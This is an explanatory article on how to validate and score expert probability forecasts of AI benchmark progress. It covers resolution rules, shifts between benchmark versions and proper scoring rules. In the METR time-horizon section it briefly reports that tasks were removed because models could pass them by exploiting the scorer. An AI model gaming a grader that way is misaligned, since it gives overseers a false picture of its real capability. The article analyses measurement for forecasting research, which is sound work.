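# Validating expert probability forecasts of AI benchmark progress against historical records

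## What is being checked, and against which record

Validating a probability forecast means comparing the probabilities someone stated in advance with what later happened. This is hard for many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because their targets are vague or far off. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that nobody could yet grade predictions of artificial general intelligence because no such system had arrived. The term roughly means a system able to do most economically valuable work as well as people. Forecasts about benchmarks are easier to validate. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The highest score any system has reached by a given date is the state of the art on that benchmark,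 and anyone can look it up afterwards.

One example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its first three difficulty tiers contain 300 problems, and according to Our World in Data, many of them might take a specialist hours or days. A system earns one point for each correct final answer, with no partial credit, so each problem solved raises the score by about a third of a percentage point. On April 16, 2025, the highest score was 19%, held by OpenAI's o4-mini.

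*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) showed experts that figure and asked for the highest accuracy that any AI model would have achieved by January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031. For each date, the experts gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. An expert who answered 30%, 40% and 55% for 2026 (invented numbers) would see a one-in-four chance that the best score is 30% or lower, even odds that it is above or below 40%, and a one-in-four chance that it is above 55%. Such answers form an elicited distribution, meaning the probabilities or quantiles that a person states for an uncertain quantity in reply to structured questions. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, and percentiles are quantiles expressed in hundredths.

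### Three forms of one forecast

Write M(t) for the best score that anyone has reported by date t. Forecasters can express their beliefs about M(t) in three ways.

The score form fixes a date, and the forecaster spreads probability over the possible scores, as in the example above and in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* The threshold form fixes both a date and a score, and the forecaster gives a single probability, as in Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* The date form fixes only the score, and the forecaster spreads probability over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* contains an example based on the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI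 system completes with a stated success rate. In a survey launched on April 20, 2026, panelists forecast when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. They also used the score form to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any system would reach by the end of 2026.

The forms are different views of one set of beliefs. Let T(c) be the first date on which the best score reaches c. A record cannot fall once somebody has set it, so the best score has reached c by date t exactly when T(c) is no later than t:

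P(T(c) ≤ t) = P(M(t) ≥ c)

The left side of the identity is the date form, and the right side is the threshold form. The score form follows because the score that M(t) has a 25% chance of exceeding is the 75th percentile of M(t). The identity no longer holds if the benchmark's owner changes the problems or withdraws a published score.

Surveys of AI researchers have worded the date form in two ways, and the survey of machine learning researchers in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used both. Under "fixed years", respondents estimated how likely a milestone was within 1, 5 and 10 years. Under "fixed probabilities", they estimated how many years would pass before its probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

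Three numbers do not determine a whole distribution, so analysts usually fit a curve to fill in the rest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes fitting a gamma distribution, which has a lower limit but no upper one, to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability. Murphy and colleagues use a beta distribution for quantities with limits on both sides, such as a percentage score, and warn that the result may be less reliable in the tails. For example, the invented expert's three percentiles allow any probability from 0% to 25% for a score of 85% or more, while a beta curve fitted to them gives about 1%. She could have believed the probability was 10% and still stated the same percentiles. If the score then landed above 85%, the forecast would look worse partly because of the choice of curve.

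### Who asks and who answers

Four organisations have collected many of the public forecasts of this kind. AI Impacts, a nonprofit research group, surveys researchers who have published in AI. Metaculus, an online platform, combines forecasts from anyone who chooses to take part. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI researchers, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. It earlier held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments about catastrophic risks. AI Digest, which explains AI to general readers, runs a yearly survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

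A superforecaster is someone selected for high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of those on the institute's panel ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The others did well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Both the tournament and the site dealt with geopolitics. AI researchers know the systems but mostly have no measured record as forecasters. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise on questions about artificial general intelligence.

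The remaining forecasters are volunteers. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded to AI Digest's first survey, and they could skip questions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites readers to take part on the same terms. People who choose their own questions may choose the ones they feel sure about, and different questions may draw different forecasters. On Metaculus, 293 people forecast whether FrontierMath scores would pass 85% before 2026, while 22 forecast the best score at the end of 2025. Invited experts also select themselves, since they can decline to take part.

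### Coherence, agreement and external validity

Coherence means that one person's probabilities fit together. The 25th percentile cannot be above the median. The chance of reaching 60% cannot exceed the chance of reaching 50% by the same date, and the chance of reaching a given score cannot fall as the deadline gets later. If the invented expert, with her 75th percentile at 55%, also gave a 30% chance of a score above 85% on the same day, she would contradict herself.

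Experts' real answers fail such tests. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, used both the fixed-years and the fixed-probabilities wording. The two wordings are logically equivalent except that they sample different points on the same curve, yet the choice of wording affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey. In a later survey of this type, Sarma and colleagues put the effect at ten to fifteen years for a single definition of advanced AI. Each respondent in that later survey saw only one wording, so the difference is between two halves of the sample and does not show that any individual was inconsistent, but the two sets of answers cannot both be right about the same event. Comparing them cannot show which is closer to the truth, and the 2017 survey found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature either.

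Although incoherence counts against a forecast, coherence is very weak evidence that the forecast is accurate. Two people can give probabilities of 2% and 90% that the same score will pass 85% next year, even if each person's forecasts are all consistent with one another.

Agreement concerns several people. To measure it, Murphy and colleagues pool the experts' fitted distributions into one and split its variance into two parts:

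total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The average on the right reflects how unsure each expert is, and the variance of the means reflects how far the experts differ from one another. Chart readers can easily confuse the two. A band that covers the middle half of the experts' medians shows only disagreement, so it can be narrow even when every expert is very unsure, and it does not have a 50% chance of containing the outcome.

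Experts may agree because they have all seen the same good evidence, or because they share a mistake. AI Digest's survey could have caused a shared mistake. It asked about Cybench, a benchmark of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and its materials gave the state of the art as 35%. A US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's model o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later acknowledged. Respondents who started from 35% would all have started ten percentage points too low, and a narrow spread of answers would not have revealed the error.

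An agreement check can also be mistaken for a forecast about the world when the question asks about opinion. One LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The institute first reported the average answer as the probability of each scenario. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal objected that these are different quantities. The institute changed its wording but maintained that its main findings stood. The objection seems right. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 25% for "rapid" although she gives that scenario no chance. The question can be scored in 2030, but the score will measure how well panelists predicted the panel's choices.

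External validity here means how well stated probabilities agree with what happens. Its central component is calibration, which means that events a forecaster gives a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. One outcome is rarely enough to judge validity, because an event with a 70% probability fails to happen three times in ten. The check therefore requires many forecasts and a way to score them.

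Forecasts can disagree with each other and still be externally valid. Suppose one forecaster knows only that three in ten new benchmarks pass some mark within a year, and says 30% every time. A colleague with inside knowledge of upcoming models says 80% for some benchmarks and 5% for others. Both can be well calibrated over many benchmarks, even though they differ on every one. The colleague's forecasts are more useful because they separate likely cases from unlikely ones, but only the outcomes can confirm that she separates them correctly.

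### Two historical records

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) had specialists rate the importance of research questions from 1 to 5. The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress received the highest mean rating, 4.62, although only eight people rated it. Its wording suggested using "historical data/near-term progress" for this. "Historical data" can mean two different things, which are useful for answering different questions.

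One record consists of the forecasters' past forecasts and their outcomes. Each entry needs the person or group who made the forecast, the distribution they stated, the date they stated it, and the result. The date matters because forecasters' knowledge can change quickly. AI Digest's first survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. During that time, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the highest known FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%, though the organisers marked the higher figure as unconfirmed. Two respondents a month apart were answering the same question with very different knowledge, so an average of their forecasts would not represent what either of them believed.

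This record can show whether particular people's probabilities on particular kinds of question matched how often the events happened. It can also show whether they tend to guess too low or state ranges that are too narrow. These findings may not hold for other kinds of question. Sarma and colleagues caution that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, precisely worded questions may be poorly calibrated on long and vague ones. A superforecaster's results on elections and conflicts are some evidence about her judgment of mathematics scores, but a series of past forecasts about benchmarks would be stronger evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left open whether near-term progress can validate forecasts for later years before those years arrive.

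The other record consists of past events, whether or not anybody forecast them, that are similar enough to the one being forecast for their frequencies to inform its probability. Statisticians call this a reference class. The score histories of older benchmarks are an obvious candidate. One could count how often the best score rose from around 20% to above 50% within a year, and compare that frequency with an expert's probability that a benchmark now at 20% will do the same. This comparison is possible long before the organisers resolve the forecast by a stated rule and source.

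The record of events alone cannot show whether an expert is mistaken or well informed. Suppose that scores rose by the forecast amount on three of ten comparable benchmarks, and an expert gives a 60% probability that the next one will do the same. She may be too optimistic, or she may know of a new training method that none of the ten cases reflects. Her accuracy on earlier forecasts that departed from the base rate would help to decide between these explanations, but few forecasters have a record that detailed.

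Sometimes the reference class contains almost no past cases. LEAP panelists also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved at the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer remarked that this was not much to go on. The superforecaster replied that the question had not felt harder than others, and that only his eventual accuracy would show whether it was.

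Benchmarks offer many more past cases, but their records have problems that a list of scores does not show. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind benchmark forecasts, reports that some new versions of benchmarks changed the scale, that testing procedures changed over time, and that many observations depended on a few sources.

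## Fixing the outcome: benchmark scores as historical data

A benchmark score depends on both the AI system and how it is measured. Fabricio Costa's audit, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, lists factors that can change a score even when the underlying model stays the same: the benchmark version, the prompts and software around the model, the computing budget, and the judge or procedure that grades the answers. A forecast of "the best score by December 31" has no definite outcome until someone specifies all of these. Forecasting organisations specify them in a resolution rule, which they publish with the question and later use to settle it.

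### What a resolution rule has to settle

In its survey for 2025, AI Digest asked what the best performance on OSWorld would be by the end of that year. OSWorld is a set of 369 computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, bet on the same question under detailed rules in *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*

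A resolution rule has to specify the benchmark's version first, because owners add, repair and remove tasks. For Cybench, Binksmith and colleagues stated in advance that only the 40 tasks from the benchmark's original publication in August 2024 would count, even if its owners changed the set. The OSWorld rule on Manifold doesn't specify a version, and traders later argued about which version counted.

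The rule must also cover tools and the number of attempts. For OSWorld, helper software around the model is acceptable as long as the AI system gets no systematic advantage over the people who provided the human comparison. That excludes PASS@k, in which a system tries each task k times and an automatic grader picks the best attempt. A system that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count the result because it was the best of five attempts. They reasoned that a human engineer fixing such a problem generally cannot see the tests that decide whether the fix works. But on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, they accepted a score that Claude 3.5 Sonnet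 reached with 128 attempts per task, so "best AI performance" meant different things within one survey.

Extra attempts cost money, so the rule needs a limit on computing too. AI Digest's limit is human cost parity: an AI system may not use more computing than one could buy with the wages of people doing the same work to the same level. This is awkward to apply when the system solves only some of the questions. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, on an index that combines 37 benchmarks, sets out a procedure:

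1. The resolver ranks the questions by what it would cost people to solve them.
2. If the AI solved 40% of the questions, the resolver adds up the human cost of the cheapest 40%.
3. For each question the AI missed, the resolver adds the cost of the most expensive question in that cheap group.

Suppose ten questions would cost people $10, $20 and so on up to $100, and the AI solves any four. The four cheapest cost $100 together and the six misses add $40 each, so the AI's run may cost up to $340. Someone still has to estimate the human costs, and the AI's costs may be uncertain as well. Binksmith and colleagues marked o3's 24% on FrontierMath as unconfirmed because they had interpolated it from estimates of what o3 and human mathematicians would cost.

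Rules also differ on whose report counts. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* uses one public leaderboard, or a consensus of reliable sources if the leaderboard goes out of date. Manifold's *Will SotA on SWE-Lancer (Diamond) reach 400K USD (80%) in 2025?* accepts any credible report, including one from a major AI laboratory. This choice affects how much progress the record shows. AI Digest's starting figure for FrontierMath after o3 was 24%, from OpenAI's internal testing, while the final 40.7% came from tests by Epoch AI, whose own best result for o3 was about 18.7%. The gain over the year was therefore 22 percentage points by Epoch AI's measurements alone, but about 17 if one starts from OpenAI's figure.

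A cut-off date can apply to the model's release, to the test or to publication of the result. One Manifold question on METR's time horizon required the model to be released by February 28, 2026, and METR to report its horizon by April 30. The resolver of the Epoch Capabilities Index question may include a model released in 2026 but tested after the year ended. These allowances matter because evaluators cannot test every model promptly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that measurements may come some time after a release and that METR may skip some releases entirely. So, apart from measurement noise, the best reported score is a lower bound on what existing models could have achieved.

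Finally, the rules should cover what happens if the owner changes or withdraws the benchmark. For the Epoch Capabilities Index question, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has the final say. He uses the latest official scores at the end of the year, but may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous if their meaning has changed. He may also adjust or disqualify scores if there is evidence that training on the test material raised them substantially. Naming a judge is better than leaving the matter open, but forecasters then have to predict his decisions as well as the score.

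### When a new version changes the scale

Some rules allow a successor to replace the original benchmark. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allows an updated METR task suite if it is a clear successor and its tasks are about as difficult as old tasks of the same length. METR's previous update suggests that this condition is hard to meet.

When METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also changed its testing software, which had a relatively small effect. The removals and edits mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring and tasks that models could pass by exploiting the scorer. Estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones. One version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214. For models since 2023, the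 horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, in which case it now estimates a slightly different quantity.

Costa fitted a line to seven systems with estimates under both versions:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor, so one correction converts any forecast from the old version to the new. Costa estimated β at 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), and a slope above 1 means that longer horizons need a larger correction.

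Suppose, for simplicity, that the two versions agree at one hour. An old horizon of 4 hours then becomes 5.3 hours on the new version, and 16 hours becomes 28. A forecaster whose median of 4 hours was exactly right on the old tasks would look too cautious against the published outcome of 5.3 hours. Her range would also be too narrow. If she had put the middle half of her probability between 2 and 8 hours, a factor of four, the same belief would span a factor of 5.3 on the new version. Growth rates would also change, with each doubling on the old version becoming an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one.

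An analyst who knows the line can convert the forecast one percentile at a time, because a rising line keeps the percentiles in order. But nobody knows the line precisely. If we still assume agreement at one hour, an old horizon of 16 hours could become 17 to 47 hours, based on the two ends of Costa's interval. Individual systems also scatter around the line.

The evidence suggests a slope above 1, but it is weak. Leaving out any one of the seven systems gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system produced the result. But Costa calculates that a comparison of seven systems had only a 63% chance of detecting a departure from 1 of the size he found, and that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems. He also treats the old horizons as exact, although METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 under version 1.0 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Independent random errors in the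 old horizons would normally lower the slope, so they probably don't explain a slope above 1.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the data. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.312 for raw percentages but 0.976 for log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. On the log-odds scale, the new test looks like a simple shift of the old one, although the interval from 0.793 to 1.159 is also consistent with other relationships. Costa proposes that benchmark owners test a planned set of systems, chosen from across the range of old scores, on both versions. This is not always possible in retrospect. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from version 1.0, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

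Costa's full record contains 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, up to August 12, 2026. Of its 71 substantive quantitative events, most of them benchmark results, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. An error in METR's tasks or methods could affect all 52 at once, so they provide far less evidence than 52 independent measurements would. The 73.2% may not hold for AI evaluation in general, because the record is an audit sample and Costa selected systems partly for the data his intended analysis needed.

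Scores can also change without a new version number. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a mistake in the statistical model lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. A historical record therefore needs each score's retrieval date. More changes are likely, since METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the version 1.1 tasks as nearly saturated, with too few still difficult for the best models.

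### Outcomes that moved in the 2025 survey

AI Digest's 2025 survey had unusually detailed rules, but several of its outcomes and starting points still changed. The clearest case is OSWorld, for which Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, first gave the best score as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the revision doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. The computer science students who served as the human comparison scored 72.4%, so the revision would also have changed the answer to a question on whether AI would beat their score from no to yes.

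According to Epoch AI's analysis, an update in July changed most of OSWorld's tasks, later edits altered 10% of the instructions, and 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the web. On Manifold, traders disagreed about whether results on a revised edition, OSWorld-Verified, should count. One trader compared systems with scores on both editions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26–28% on the original and almost 36% on the revised edition, while an OpenAI agent scored 36% on the original and about 31% on the revised edition, so no simple correction upwards or downwards would fit both. Lifland first wrote that the market should be resolved using the best available estimate of the score on the original tasks. Another trader later concluded that the revised edition did count. The market settled on the range from 70% to 80%, in line with AI Digest's official figure, though different traders would have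 won if the earlier figure of 66.3% had been used.

For RE-Bench, the median forecast of 1.1 was very close to the final score of 1.13, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. The organisers had asked about the original seven tasks, and the final score covers only five. If the winning model, Gemini 3 Pro, had averaged 0.5 on the two missing tasks, its seven-task score would have been 0.95. The final score could also be too low, because Epoch AI considers it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if tested.

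The organisers updated the reference starting scores several weeks after the survey opened, while people were still answering. Some respondents who expected slow progress on SWE-bench Verified seem to have reasoned from the older score of 55%. Epoch AI's summary also lists o3's 71.7% as a starting score, although Binksmith and colleagues had refused to count it. The final score was 80.9%, so progress over the year was 26 points measured from 55% and 9 points measured from 71.7%. On FrontierMath, o3's reported result had already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before it was announced.

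Other questions depended on categories that a company controlled. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI's own ratings of dangerous capabilities would rise in each of four areas. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its rating scheme and dropped persuasion as a category, so the organisers voided the persuasion question, and its median forecast of 40% can't be checked. The new scheme also treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks differently. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question on those risks ambiguous as well, but Epoch AI's later table lists the outcome as "Yes".

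Voiding questions at random does little harm. But if companies tended to drop categories in which their models were about to reach a high rating, the remaining questions would make such ratings look rarer than they are. Analysts should report voided questions alongside the scored ones.

### How often resolvers make mistakes

Even a clear rule can produce a wrong outcome if the person or program applying it makes a mistake. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured how often this happened with an automated resolver. Three AI agents searched the web and answered each of 1,499 questions, and a fourth agent, running on a different model, stepped in when they disagreed. The questions mostly concerned politics, economics, courts and international affairs.

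A human expert then resolved a random 100 of the questions, taking an average of 13 minutes each, and found four errors. The AI resolver had given the wrong yes-or-no answer to two questions and had answered two others that it should have annulled because the necessary data were unavailable. Bosse and colleagues estimate the overall error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They assume the expert's answers are correct, and their estimate applies to an AI resolver working on general news, so people who resolve benchmark questions may do better or worse. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, but that figure is little evidence of the error rate among the rest.

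Wrong answers do most damage to confident forecasts. Suppose a resolver gets 2% of yes-or-no questions wrong at random, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives many events a 99% probability. The share that the resolver records as having happened will be

0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.970

A forecaster who gives 99% to each of a hundred events expects one miss. If the record contains three, she looks overconfident, but errors in the record may account for the extra misses. Such errors would not affect her 50% forecasts, because errors in the two directions cancel out. It makes sense to recheck the outcomes by hand before criticising a forecaster for misses at 99%.

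### When the outcome is an opinion

Some questions have no score to look up, so organisers settle them by counting opinions. The outcome of the LEAP scenario question is the share of panelists who choose each description of AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a probability. A forecast of a share is different from a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that she has a 55% chance of winning. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected to reporting the share as a probability in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, before titotal did.

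titotal then separated three questions that the report had run together: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" most often, and what share of panelists will choose it. The survey contained only the last. In titotal's example for the panel's most common choice, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is

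0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

which is well above her 23% for rapid progress itself. Now suppose that 90% and 20% are instead the shares of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" in each case. Her expected share is again 36%, and this is her best answer if the organisers score squared errors, as titotal reports they do. If they scored absolute errors, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. The expected share is certain to match her probability of rapid progress only if she expects the whole panel to recognise what happened, so that everyone chooses "rapid" when progress is rapid and nobody does otherwise.

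One of the LEAP report's authors replied to Bouchard that the design relied on intersubjective resolution, which means settling a question by a group's judgment. This lets the organisers reward accuracy where no objective measure exists, which is a good reason to include such a question. The Institute's corrected report describes the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". titotal would also ask panelists directly how likely they think each scenario is. This seems the better design, since the direct answers would show what panelists believe and their predictions about the panel could still be scored.

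The new wording cannot show how respondents understood the question. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread it. The 23% may therefore combine answers to different questions, and a poor score in 2030 could result from misreading as easily as from bad judgment about AI or about the panel.

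## Scoring a probability distribution against one outcome

Once the organisers have determined the outcome, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a single number. The right rule depends on whether the forecaster gave one probability, a few percentiles or a full distribution. A badly chosen rule can reward forecasters for giving a forecast they don't believe.

### Why honest reporting pays

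Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the roll of a die to show how a scoring rule can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, and she believes a six has a one-in-six chance. She will average 0.72 if she reports 17% and 0.80 if she reports 5%, so she does better by reporting a more extreme probability than she believes. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than their real beliefs, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

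The Brier score is a strictly proper rule for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but states p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this identity to prove that the Brier score is strictly proper. Only the term (p − q)² depends on what she states, and it is smallest when p equals q. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she states 70% and 0.25 if she states 90%. Absolute error, |p − x|, doesn't have this property. With the same belief, her expected absolute error is 0.42 if she states 70% and 0.30 if she states 100%.

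Propriety is easy to lose by accident. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a Brier Index, defined as 100% × (1 − √B) for an average Brier score B. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50%, which is easier to explain than a Brier score of 0.25. They first described the index as strictly proper, but withdrew the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index equals 100% minus the absolute error, so it rewards overstating certainty. This distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows. In their example of ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best forecast was already very close to 70%.

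Prizes can cause the same trouble. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on luck and skill in prediction tournaments, points out that a forecaster's bonus must be proportional to a proper score, and that paying it only above a threshold spoils the incentive to forecast honestly.

Metaculus divides its tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total score, and regards this as essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions. That condition is harder to meet with benchmark questions, because one new model can raise the best score on several of them at once.

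### Formulas for probabilities, curves and percentiles

The Brier score suits the threshold form of a forecast, such as a probability that the best FrontierMath score will pass 85% before 2026. The logarithmic score suits it too:

log score = ln(probability given to what happened)

A higher logarithmic score is better, and zero is perfect. The score penalizes misplaced confidence severely. According to Metaculus, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Giving zero probability to something that happens yields a score of negative infinity, so one question resolved incorrectly can ruin a confident forecaster's average.

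For a full curve over possible scores, the log score uses the height of the curve at the outcome y:

log score = ln f(y)

The height f(y) is the probability density at y, roughly the probability per percentage point around y. Metaculus adds a small constant to every forecaster's density to prevent extreme penalties.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also needs a full curve, but uses all of it. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the result is x or lower:

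CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x, and 0 otherwise. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that, at each x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the result be x or lower?" The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible x. A lower CRPS is better, and its units are those of the outcome, so the CRPS of a benchmark forecast is in percentage points.

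Many experts give only percentiles, and for these the natural choice is the quantile score, or pinball score. If q is the stated quantile at level τ (0.75 for the 75th percentile), then

quantile score = τ(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

Lower scores are better, and an expert gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose she considers raising her reported 75th percentile by one point. This lowers her score by 0.75 if the outcome is higher and raises it by 0.25 if the outcome is lower. At her true 75th percentile, the chances of these are 25% and 75%, so the change would not improve her expected score.

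The invented expert gave 30%, 40% and 55% as her quartiles for FrontierMath. If the outcome were 50%, she would score 5 on the first quartile, 5 on the second and 1.25 on the third. The CRPS is twice the average of such scores over all quantile levels from 0 to 1.

The quantile score is more practical for three-percentile forecasts because it evaluates only the percentiles the expert gave, while a log score would also depend on the curve an analyst fitted. But a quantile score of three quartiles doesn't reflect what the expert believed about the tails. Waghmare and Ziegel report a proof that even with scores of full curves, two distributions can have almost the same expected score but differ in their upper tails. This matters for quantities without an upper limit, such as time horizons.

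### A narrow and a wide forecast

On OSWorld, the official best score moved from 66.3% to 72.6%. Suppose two forecasters both had the survey's median of 60% and used normal curves, with invented standard deviations of 10 points for one and 20 for the other.

| Forecast | CRPS at 66.3 | Log score at 66.3 | CRPS at 72.6 | Log score at 72.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (standard deviation 10) | 3.87 | −3.42 | 7.95 | −4.02 |
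| Wide (standard deviation 20) | 5.46 | −3.96 | 7.74 | −4.11 |

If the outcome is 66.3%, the narrow forecast scores better than the wide one on both the log score and the CRPS. If the outcome is 72.6%, the narrow forecast still has the better log score, but the wide forecast has the better CRPS. Both results are valid because both scoring rules are strictly proper.

The log score depends only on the density at 72.6. The narrow curve is 1.80% per point there and the wide one is 1.64%, because the wide curve has spread much of its probability over scores far from the outcome. The CRPS counts that distant probability differently, as an equivalent formula makes clear:

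CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the forecast's average distance from the outcome, and the second is a deduction for its spread. The narrow forecast gets 13.59 − 5.64 = 7.95, and the wide one gets 19.02 − 11.28 = 7.74. The wide forecast is further from the outcome on average, but its larger deduction gives it the lower score. The rules rank these two forecasts differently whenever the outcome is between about 12 and 13.6 points from the median.

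The CRPS does not generally favour wide forecasts. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) compares a forecast that is too wide with one that is too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast has the better expected log score, but the narrow one has the better expected CRPS. A strictly proper rule guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel add that rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

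Du argues that analysts should always include the log score among the rules they report. His main objection to the CRPS is how it scores forecasts with two peaks, which are plausible for benchmarks. Suppose an expert expects a score near 80% if a rumoured model comes out in time and near 40% if it doesn't, with equal chances and a standard deviation of 3 points around each. She considers 60% practically impossible, yet that outcome would give her a CRPS of 9.2, better than the 10.4 she would get at 40%. This happens because the CRPS is always best when the outcome lands on the forecast's median, however little probability lies there. Her log score at 60% would rightly be very poor.

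This is a good argument for reporting the log score when forecasters drew the full curves themselves. The argument is weaker when an analyst drew the curve through three percentiles, because the density at the outcome then depends partly on the analyst's choices.

### What a median can be judged on

Published summaries often give only a median. The median forecast for OSWorld was off by 12.6 points. Absolute error is a fair way to grade a median because the quantile score at the 50% level is half the absolute error, although on yes-or-no questions absolute error encourages forecasters to exaggerate.

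But the error doesn't show whether the forecaster was suitably uncertain. Both forecasters in the example missed by 12.6 points. A score of 72.6% or more had a 10% chance under the narrow forecast and a 26% chance under the wide one, so the same miss should surprise the first forecaster much more than the second. Someone who reported only a median of 60% could have held either view. Tests of calibration need the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome (the PIT value), which is 0.90 for the narrow forecast and 0.74 for the wide one and can't be calculated from the median alone.

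A long series of medians is somewhat more informative. About half of the outcomes should land above their medians, and if four-fifths do, the forecasters have probably been guessing too low. But nobody can tell whether their ranges were too narrow, because they gave only medians.

### Scores near the ceiling

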